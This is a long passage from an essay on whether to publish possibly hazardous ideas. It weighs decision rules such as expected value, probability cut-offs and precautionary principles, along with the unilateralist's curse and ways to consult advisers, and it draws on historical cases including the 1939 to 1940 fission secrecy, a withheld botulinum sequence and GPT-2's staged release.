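A more damaging objection is that the answer depends on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Kosonen points out that the chance of a pandemic ending civilisation between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for every other hour. Someone who ignored them all would be ignoring a serious risk. Suppose that an idea could lead to catastrophe in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. A person who applies Buffon's cut-off to each one separately ignores them all and publishes, even though their combined probability is 1 in 2,500, which gives an expected loss of 400 against a benefit of 100. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that no theory of this type can avoid the problem.

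Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, called tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends of the ranking, so someone using it would add the 20 catastrophes together and take them seriously. Cibinel (2023) argues that even the careful versions lead people either to reach fanatical verdicts in some cases or to prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Kosonen (2022) finds that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited through a series of trades, much like the fanatic with the coin game.

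Risks can also add up across people. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have an idea worth 10 units with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. Each could ignore the risk under Buffon's cut-off and publish. If all of them did, they would gain 10,000 units in total but run a nearly 2 per cent risk of the catastrophe, an expected loss of almost 20,000 units. Kosonen gives the example of several asteroid defences, each so unlikely to hit the asteroid that no operator bothers to fire, although firing them all would probably save the Earth.

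Even if a cut-off could be defended against these objections, it would seldom exempt an idea from the worst-case rule. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. One publication can change those figures only slightly, but its effect would fall below Monton's cut-off only if it accounted for less than one part in 67 trillion of the pandemic risk. Hardly any idea with a real mechanism for causing harm contributes so little. Buffon's cut-off would exclude far more ideas, but it would also imply that drivers needn't wear a seat belt on any particular trip.

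*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes low objective chances, such as those in a lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect doubt about how the world works. The probability assigned to a suspected hazard is nearly always the second kind. The uncertainty of such an estimate is not enough reason to round it down to zero, because the history of experts' safety calculations suggests that uncertain estimates are also the most likely to be far too low.

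### Precautionary principles

The worst-case rule closely resembles the precautionary principle, whose many versions agree only that people need not wait for proof before guarding against a threat. Wilson complains that Europeans invoke the principle without defining it. He takes it to mean, loosely, that an activity should stop if its risk is unknown, and he asks "unknown to whom?" His example is depleted uranium, which European regulators wanted to restrict although a large body of evidence suggested that it was not especially dangerous. The same question applies to someone with a worrying idea, since a specialist may easily assess a danger that they cannot.

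The philosopher Neil Manson raised a deeper objection in 2002. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid the precaution, because one can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution would cause. Carbon emissions might make the Earth uninhabitable, but cutting them might wreck the world economy and start a nuclear war. Pascal's wager on God has the same flaw, since there might be a god who punishes people for betting. Likewise, publishing a possibly dangerous idea might arm a terrorist, but withholding it might leave the world defenceless against one, so a rule based on bare possibility would forbid both.

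The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the main problem with a strong precautionary principle is that it is paralysing, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal, and a delay in approving a drug leaves patients without it. He thinks people fail to notice this because they look only at the risks that frighten them. The same is true of a researcher who can vividly picture a misuse of their paper but not the laboratory accident it might have prevented. Sunstein does accept a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

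Three attempts to repair the principle take these objections seriously, and a person can check an idea against each of them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) kept the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but limited it to cases that meet four conditions. He took three from John Rawls's theory of justice: the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the mugger and most of Manson's inventions.

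A suspected hazard usually meets the condition about probabilities, since that is how the problem arose. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A curiosity worth 1 unit meets it, but a result that might lead to a vaccine does not. This condition also depends on silence guaranteeing something, so it fails if silence could also lead to catastrophe. The condition about unacceptable outcomes covers pandemics but probably not the supposed new botulinum toxin, which was at worst a weapon of terror.

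Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replied to Manson and Sunstein in 2015 by requiring a precaution to be proportional to the threat. In his account, this partly means being consistent, so the standard of evidence and harm that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. If a plausible mechanism and a severe outcome are enough to justify silence, the person has to ask whether silence could also lead to a severe outcome through a plausible mechanism. Silence about mirror bacteria could, because well-meaning laboratories were already working towards them, so silence could not be justified consistently. Proportionality also requires efficiency, which means choosing the precaution that sacrifices least among those that pass the consistency test. The worst-case rule often fails the efficiency requirement even when the fear is justified, because silence sacrifices more than any other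 way of keeping one dangerous sequence out of a paper.

In 2014, Nassim Taleb and four colleagues proposed instead that the precautionary principle be reserved for ruin, meaning irrecoverable harm that spreads through a whole system. They would leave local harms, however severe, to ordinary risk management. They argue that a risk of ruin that seems negligible becomes large when it is taken repeatedly. A society that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of ruin, after which it can gain no further benefits. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops, a much-disputed choice, but not to nuclear power stations.

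The test is whether the harm would spread and be beyond repair. A contagious, engineered virus clearly meets it. Anthrax does not, since it hardly ever passes from one person to another, and neither does a fault in a city's ticket machines. The test is easy to misapply to information hazards, because the information itself always spreads and nobody can recall it, even when the harm can be contained or repaired. For example, news of a software flaw can be all over the internet in an hour, but the flaw stops mattering once people install the patch.

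The argument from repetition gives a research community good reason to set its policy for many ideas at once, but it doesn't show that a tiny risk of ruin outweighs any benefit. Suppose ruin counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, and 100,000 ideas each bring 100 units and carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruin. Publishing them all brings 10 million units and an expected loss of about 630,000. Taleb and his colleagues would object that no amount of benefit makes up for ruin. In that case, the example was wrong to count ruin as a loss of 1,000,000, and the disagreement is again about whether ruin is a finite loss. Nordhaus's observation that societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin suggests that in practice they treat it as finite.

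### When the probability is a range

Many people who say they cannot assess a hazard still know something about it. They might put the chance of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss from publishing then ranges from 1 to 10,000, and the benefit of 100 falls within that range. Publishing is worth +99 at the low end and −9,900 at the high end.

Under a cautious rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989, the person judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Publishing is then worth −9,900 and silence 0, so the person withholds the idea. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, which here means both. This is disappointing for someone who hoped for guidance, but it may accurately reflect what the evidence supports.

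The cautious rule resembles the worst-case rule but differs in two ways. First, it responds to evidence, because a person who can lower the top of the range below 1 in 10,000 is free to publish. Second, it does not automatically favour silence. If the chance that silence will lead to an equal catastrophe has the same range, the worst case is −10,000 for silence and −9,900 for publishing, so the cautious person publishes. That gap of 100 units is a weak basis for the choice, but the rule provides no better one.

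Some philosophers deny that a perfectly rational person could have a range of probabilities. In 2010 Adam Elga argued for this using two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it would be foolish to turn down both. But someone who puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 per cent could do exactly that. On the cautious rule, Bet A is worth −$5 at worst and Bet B is worth −$7.50, so this person refuses each bet if they are offered one at a time. The permissive rule allows them to do the same. A rule that used the middle of the range, 45 per cent, would avoid the mistake, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too vague to justify an exact probability is also too vague to justify the exact odds that follow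 from one.

Recent defenders of ranges accept that refusing both bets is a mistake but deny that only an exact probability can prevent it. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can take Bet A to avoid ending up with neither. Elga had anticipated the appeal to planning ahead, and answered that once Bet A has gone, a person who cares only about money faces the same choice over Bet B as if Bet A had never been offered, so the plan gives them no reason to treat Bet B differently. The defenders of ranges point to other situations in which people do better by committing in advance. They also ask why it is rational to choose 45.0 per cent over 44.9 when nothing in the evidence favours it.

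The replies seem right about people with limited evidence, though Elga's bets do show a danger in deciding case by case. A laboratory might have two results that are each risky alone but safe together, such as a weakness in a vaccine and a way to correct it that would reveal the weakness. A cautious reviewer who sees them separately could block both. But Elga's argument doesn't establish which exact probability to adopt, and the decision in the running example depends on that. The midpoint between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 200 if one averages the two numbers, and the person should then withhold the idea. If one counts in factors of ten, the midpoint is 1 in 10,000, exactly the break-even probability, and both choices are equally good.

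Another weakness of ranges is that their ends are vague. Suppose nearly every reasonable estimate of the risk is far below the break-even point, but one pessimist's figure is 1 in 9,000. If the range includes it, the expected loss at the top is 111, so the cautious person withholds the idea and the permissive rule no longer recommends publishing. If the range stops at 1 in 11,000, both rules favour publishing. A single outlying estimate should not have so much influence. Some philosophers therefore want rules that take account of how far the range extends on each side. Critics reply that the simplest of these, comparing midpoints, can switch from favouring one option to favouring the other when the same unrelated risk is added to both. A person whose decision depends on whether one extreme estimate is included should treat the question as open and look for more evidence.

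### The rules compared

The table shows the results of applying the main rules to the running example, assuming that silence is safe. The loss is 1,000,000 in every column except the one for the stranger's letter, where it is 10^19 with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion.

| Rule | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Stranger's letter | Risk between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
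| Worst-case rule | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Expected value | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | No answer |
| Expected value, with losses capped at a billion | Withhold | Publish | Publish | No answer |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Withhold | Publish | Publish | No answer |
| Gardiner's principle | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Withhold, if the 100 matters little |
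| Cautious rule for ranges | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Permissive rule for ranges | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Either |

Every rule that applies to a known risk of 1 in 1,000 supports withholding the idea. At 1 in 100,000, only the worst-case rule does. This is a strong reason to doubt that rule, because it treats a risk that someone has estimated and found acceptable the same as one that nobody has examined. The rules give different answers for the stranger's letter, but a person can dismiss the letter without choosing among them because it offers no mechanism. The serious disagreement is in the last column, where other respectable rules also support withholding the idea, and a person who does so is not making a mistake in reasoning.

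### When the tail may decide

The unlikely, extreme outcome can reasonably settle the choice when an idea meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody can describe how the idea would lead to the catastrophe, in enough detail for another person to find fault with the description.
2. The harm would be beyond repair and could spread.
3. The probability that publishing *adds* to the catastrophe could, on reasonable estimates and not just one outlying guess, be above the break-even point.
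4. Silence has no catastrophe of its own that meets the same standard of evidence.
5. What the world loses through silence is small, or people can get it later or by some other route.

The first condition comes from Manson's objection and Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes, and the second from Taleb and his colleagues. The third is the break-even calculation, adapted for people who have only a range. The fourth comes from Steel. The fifth is Gardiner's condition about gains. Without it, people following a cautious rule would give up any benefit, however large, because the rule is based only on the worst outcome.

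If someone works out how to make a known virus more contagious and has no defensive use for the method, it probably meets all five conditions, and they can keep it private without first estimating the risk. The botulinum sequence failed the second condition. An essay about AI takeover fails the third as far as training data is concerned, because one essay is far too small a share of what a model is trained on. The warning about mirror bacteria failed the fourth. If an idea fails any of the conditions, its worst outcome still counts, but only in proportion to its probability, alongside the other possible effects of publishing it or staying silent.

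The mousepox paper is the hardest of these cases to classify. It meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the fourth depends on how likely another team was to make the same change by accident and whether drug developers needed the warning.

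## Asking for advice without spreading the idea

Researchers in the mousepox team's position probably lack some of the facts they need. Other people may have them, so the obvious step is to ask. Even someone who knows the subject as well as anybody has a statistical reason to ask.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 people have separately come upon the same idea and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes, which would release the idea however cautious the others were.

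Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and it can arise even if they all mean well and none is reckless. In the model, each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the person with the most favourable estimate decides for the whole group. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item at auction tends to win it and pay too much. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

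Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, saying that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that the 20 people make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same misleading textbook, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication stays close to 5 per cent.

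### Remedies

A person who cannot reach the others can still allow for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers an idea that is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose five people have the idea and each judges it correctly three times in four. One of them favours publishing, and that judgement alone implies a 75 per cent chance that publication would do good. But the decision matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are silent because they judged the idea harmful, the chance that it is good drops to 1 in 28.

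If all five reason this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, so silence is no longer evidence of their views. The stable solution is for those in favour to publish only some of the time. The table applies the same assumptions to a group of 15, where those in favour would publish about 14.5 per cent of the time, and compares other ways of deciding.

| How the 15 people decide | A harmful idea gets out | A good idea stays secret |
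|---|---|---|
| Anyone in favour publishes | 99% | Almost never |
| Those in favour publish 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One person, picked in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |
| Anyone against can veto | Almost never | 99% |

A vote helps far more than clever reasoning by isolated people. Bostrom and his co-authors also prefer to have people talk or vote where they can. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. With an information hazard, however, the disputed act may be telling the others about it.

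For someone who can't consult anyone, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote among all the people able to publish, and going ahead only if a majority would approve. This is a weak check because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it may stop someone who knows that they are unusually optimistic. The people able to publish have often spent years acquiring the means to do so because they thought the work worthwhile. A fair vote, real or imagined, would therefore also include some of the people who moved to other subjects because they thought the work too dangerous.

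### When one person can suppress a good idea

The bottom row of the table shows the reverse case. If 20 reviewers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a valuable paper dangerous, and any one of them can block it, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 64 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse and give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. The curse is therefore a reason not to let the most extreme judgement decide, rather than a reason for silence as such. If every member of a panel followed the worst-case rule, the panel would block nearly every paper that anyone could find a reason to suspect.

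Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, is an objection to deciding by imagined vote. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that defiant individuals have often done good, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that past societies suppressed so much independent action that the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them towards the right amount.

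*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this suppression continues through lost funding, lawsuits and the wish to fit in, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. The post says that people who want others to hold back should name specific harms. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for more caution, but says the harms there are widely understood. The dangers of mirror bacteria were not widely understood, and they surprised scientists who had hoped to make the bacteria.

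In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) explains when the curse needs attention. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Society has no equivalent safeguard for very rare disasters, poorly regulated activities or new technologies, so individuals have to be more careful in those areas. A suspected hazard often belongs to all three groups, and no later stage can catch the mistake of publishing it.

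### Experiments on the curse

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people fall into the trap in eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined situations, and members of the public played games for money. People often went ahead when the step looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes held them back from a step that looked good. The tendency to go ahead was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. The dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

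In one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint that is between 51 and 100 per cent reliable. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of this game, approximates the results with a simple formula. In a group of three, the average player insisted on B if a hint pointing to it was at least 76 per cent reliable, which is almost exactly the best policy. In a group of 40, players required 77 per cent reliability when they should have required about 96. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the reliability they required by about four percentage points. The players seem to have treated their own evidence sensibly but almost ignored how many other people could act.

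Experience may correct this, but someone with a dangerous idea usually decides once and may never learn whether the decision was right. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of government auctions in which firms avoided overpaying remarkably well. Those firms bid repeatedly and find out what they bought.

### How to ask

Anyone who hears the idea could spread it, so the number of advisers has to be small. Suppose each person judges correctly 75 per cent of the time, a majority decides, and each adviser has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the idea.

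| People judging, including the author | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 7 | 7% | 11% |

Expanding the group from five people to seven raises the risk of a leak slightly more than it lowers the risk of a wrong verdict. Two to four advisers are enough unless a wrong verdict would be much worse than a leak.

The first message should describe the type of idea and leave out its content. "I may have found a way round a common safety check, and I can't find it in print" is enough for an expert to say whether they are the right person to ask and how to talk securely. The sender can then add detail gradually and stop as soon as the expert can answer. According to notes on information hazards collected by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start charitable projects, an argument about a danger often still works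 when made a few levels more abstract. With an idea hazard, even an abstract description may reveal too much, so the first message should name only the field.

The advisers should together know whether the idea would work, who might misuse it and who could defend against it. They should also have different incentives. Flu researchers who made viruses more dangerous relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own, and Armstrong criticises them for this. People who study threats have an incentive to exaggerate danger, as Nonlinear's notes point out, because new threats justify their jobs. Consulting one person from each group is therefore better than consulting two from the same group.

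Each adviser should then write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines in a room of actors who all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The volunteers went along with the actors about 32 per cent of the time. Among 37 others who answered in writing, without hearing anyone, the error rate was below 0.7 per cent, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Judging a hazard is much harder than judging a line, so a confident first speaker may well have more influence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews later versions of the experiment, including one in which a single ally cut conformity to about 5.5 per cent. In another, conformity rose to 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the volunteer's own group and fell to 8 per cent when they were outsiders. A panel of friends from one research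 community is therefore a poor way to find out what each of them thinks.

An adviser who answers only "publish" or "don't publish" leaves out most of what they know. It is more useful to ask whether they think the chance of catastrophe is above or below the break-even point, what mechanism they have in mind, and what evidence would change their answer. A written record of their reasons lets a later reviewer see which ones no longer hold and whether several advisers relied on the same fact. If they did, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

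### A formal panel

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that a committee approve every decision to withhold material as hazardous. The committee would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge is proprietary, an AI company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still have to name an outside reviewer for research that is claimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For research used to justify releasing a system, the committee would have to be a standing body that keeps minutes.

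The members fill in and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible this is, and how much harm to expect;
3. whether removing details or limiting access would reduce the danger;
4. how much the researchers will release, and to whom;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

A public log then records what kind of material the researchers have withheld, the date for re-evaluation and the names of the members who signed. Anyone may challenge the restriction, and a new committee hears the challenge. At least half of its members had no part in the original decision.

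The form reverses the burden of proof in the worst-case rule. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction, so somebody who cannot say how much harm to expect might have to publish. A sensible committee would accept a range of estimates for the second part. Navaie does not say how the committee should vote. If every member has to sign, one optimist can force publication. The log can also create an attention hazard, because its readers learn that a named group is hiding a certain kind of result.

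Navaie reports no trial of the committee and describes the whole code as a proposal that still needs validation. The paper tests a different part of the proposal, a scoring scheme for published research, on eight papers. Experience with company ethics boards suggests that procedure is not enough. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends that such boards consider reviewing publications, but it also describes the board at Axon, which makes Tasers. Nine of that board's eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

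### Deferring to somebody else's fears

An adviser must also decide what to do when a colleague confides an idea about AI and calls it dangerous, but the worry seems absurd. Some AI safety researchers have debated a rule that the adviser should keep the idea secret anyway. Researchers disagree widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe, so the correct account probably looks wrong to most of them. If they all feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either the truly dangerous ideas will leak or people will confide only in those who already agree with them.

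The secrecy rule has an exception that lets the adviser speak freely about anything they already knew or later discover for themselves. Otherwise, anyone could stop them from mentioning something ordinary by declaring it hazardous. With this exception, telling the adviser about a hazard makes them no more likely to spread it. A refinement limits the secrecy to the time the adviser would have needed to find the idea alone. This is hard to apply honestly, since the hint itself may lead the adviser to the discovery.

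The rule applies only to people who learned of the idea from the worried person, and for them it is little more than an ordinary promise of confidentiality. It is worth keeping because without it few people would ask for advice at all. Critics object that some people think almost everything is hazardous, and that the rule would give the most worried person a veto. That would be a fair complaint if everyone had to defer to anyone who was worried, which would produce the bottom row of the first table.

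Asking for advice in confidence still has a drawback, because an adviser who thinks the fear is mistaken cannot refute it in public. A private second opinion and an agreed date for reconsidering would reduce this problem. An adviser can also keep an idea secret without believing that it is dangerous. Some people in biosecurity complain that their field confuses keeping a secret with believing it is dangerous. They say that advocates defer to senior figures and cannot explain the reasons for their policies, which makes outsiders suspicious. The case for deferring is weakest when one person keeps the reasons secret, as the moderator who banned discussion of Roko's basilisk did.

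### Without contacts or expertise

All this assumes that the person knows some experts. An Effective Altruism Forum user called "more better" described having odd but possibly plausible ideas about threats. The user could not tell whether the ideas were silly or important, and was wary of typing them even into a search engine. A member of the biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy offered a contact form that people could use anonymously. He asked them to leave out sensitive details and said he could arrange a phone call if necessary.

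Another reply suggested posting a vague question in public and making it gradually more specific until an expert objects. This is a bad plan. The experts may not be reading, so their silence doesn't show that the idea is safe, and the questions lead every other reader towards it.

In 2022 someone asked on the same forum how to report a new threat to human survival. In *How to disclose a new x-risk*, one respondent knew of no established procedure and recommended approaching a senior person at a trusted organisation. The questioner doubted that a well-known scientist would reply, but was told that one probably would. AIWI's *Contact Hub* for potential AI whistleblowers offers a service called Third Opinion, which lets people who are unsure whether they have found a problem consult experts without giving confidential information. Someone with a finished scientific paper can ask a journal's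 editor, since a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice.

Private channels work best for established researchers. *Consider keeping your threat models private* acknowledges that researchers outside the leading organisations will find it harder to do useful work if people discuss new dangers only with those well placed to act on them. A newcomer may therefore spend months on a danger that specialists have privately dismissed, or publish one they have agreed to withhold. Sending a short, vague message to two or three specialists takes almost no effort and could prevent both mistakes. If none of them replies, the newcomer has learned nothing about the idea and should try somebody else.

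## Choosing how much to release and when to reconsider

Once the advisers have replied, the person with the idea has options between publishing everything and saying nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break the decision into what to release, when and to whom. They point out that even by default, most AI researchers leave out some of the data, code or detail that others would need to repeat the work.

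### From full publication to silence

Convergence Analysis lists possible responses roughly from mildest to most extreme. The table adapts that list and adds the options that depend on timing.

| Response | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Critics and defenders can use all of it | Nobody can take it back |
| Publish in dry wording that stresses accidents over attacks | It attracts less notice from people looking for a weapon | A careful reader still gets the idea |
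| Publish once a remedy is ready | Attackers lose their head start | Someone else may publish first |
| Leave out one part | Most of the benefit survives if the danger lies in that part | Readers may work out what is missing |
| Release in stages | Each stage gives evidence about the next | The first stage may prompt others to build the rest |
| Tell only people who can build defences | They can start work at once | They may leak it, and unknown defenders hear nothing |
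| Keep it private and watch for others who might find it | The person can still change their mind | The world gets no benefit and no warning |
| Drop the research and destroy the notes | Nobody can steal the notes | Nobody can reconsider or help with a defence later |

Several of these options can be combined. A student who finds a weakness in a health system could report it to the authorities, leave it unpublished and help design the repair.

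In the running example, publishing everything at a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth −900. Suppose that leaving out one part keeps 70 of the 100 units of good and removes 95 per cent of the risk. The expected loss falls from 1,000 to 50, so the partial release is worth +20, which is better than silence. If the omission removes only half the risk, the expected loss is 500 and the partial release is worth −430. With these numbers, a partial release is better than silence only if the share of the risk that remains is less than a tenth of the share of the benefit that remains. Cuts might achieve that for a data hazard, but almost certainly not for an idea hazard.

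### Agreed silence: the fission papers of 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard feared nuclear chain reactions before anyone knew how to start one. In such a reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split further atoms. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading British physicists received the proposal coolly. They thought his reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he had in mind at the time, and they considered secrecy foreign to science. Szilard had predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

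In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and told their colleague Isidor Rabi that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it. Szilard tells this story in his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, and writes that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean "to assume that it would happen and take all the necessary precautions".

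Szilard did not need the worst-case rule, though his version sounds like it. If a chain reaction had a 10 per cent chance of being possible, and only one in a hundred led to a bomb in Hitler's hands, there was still a 1 in 1,000 risk of an enormous loss.

By the middle of March, teams in Paris and at Columbia had separately found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to the Paris team, led by Frédéric Joliot. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, and the journals would record who had been first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent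 British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Joliot replied on about 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late. In a second cable, he said his opinion was "to publish now".

Joliot had several reasons for publishing, according to Weart. He believed in open science and expected any private papers to reach Germany anyway. His team needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. Szilard had written in February that he might cable, but no cable had come. Fermi had written two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Some of these reasons were misunderstandings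 that one letter from Fermi might have cleared up.

*Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. This is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one refusal to withhold results undid everyone else's restraint. It is less clear that silence would have kept Germany from starting, because fission was discovered there and Niels Bohr thought the matter was already too public to hide from military experts.

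Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium, though he didn't realise it was the easiest. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same route because they had not seen its connection to fission. Protests about their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade American journals to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee of physicists published the harmless ones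 and circulated the others privately. Breit expected to print the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Walther Bothe's measurements suggested that carbon absorbed far too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and the Germans turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) suggests that publication was less likely to have mattered so much. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite, the purest that Germany made in quantity, contained about twice as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the worst American sample and nearly five times as much as the best. American manufacturers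 started with a very pure petroleum coke, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Within months of Bothe's experiment, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron that was spoiling the graphite, although Bothe apparently never heard of it directly.

The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, but they would still have had to obtain it. Keeping the figure secret therefore probably mattered less than in the usual story, in which one mistaken experiment kept Germany from building a reactor.

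People also noticed when publication stopped. A 1940 article in *Scientific American*, which the essay *Don't Worry* discusses, noted that news of fission research from Germany had abruptly stopped and raised the possibility of military censorship. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had also stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

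### Withholding one detail: the botulinum toxin

In 2013, a team studying a botulinum toxin withheld only its gene sequence because they feared that no antitoxin could stop it. The toxin, supposedly a new type H, turned out to be a hybrid of types A and F, and the sequence became public after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

This was a good candidate for a partial release, since the danger lay mainly in one piece of data that readers could not easily reconstruct without the bacterium. The danger also depended on whether any antitoxin worked, which a laboratory could test. To reduce any delay from secrecy, the team could have sent the strain to several secure laboratories at the outset and promised to release the sequence if any of them neutralised the toxin.

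### Releasing in stages: GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text more fluently than its predecessors. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Some researchers welcomed the debate this started, but others were scathing. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was futile or a way to create hype.

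By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners had found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, but also that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because two researchers at Brown University had built and released their own copy in August.

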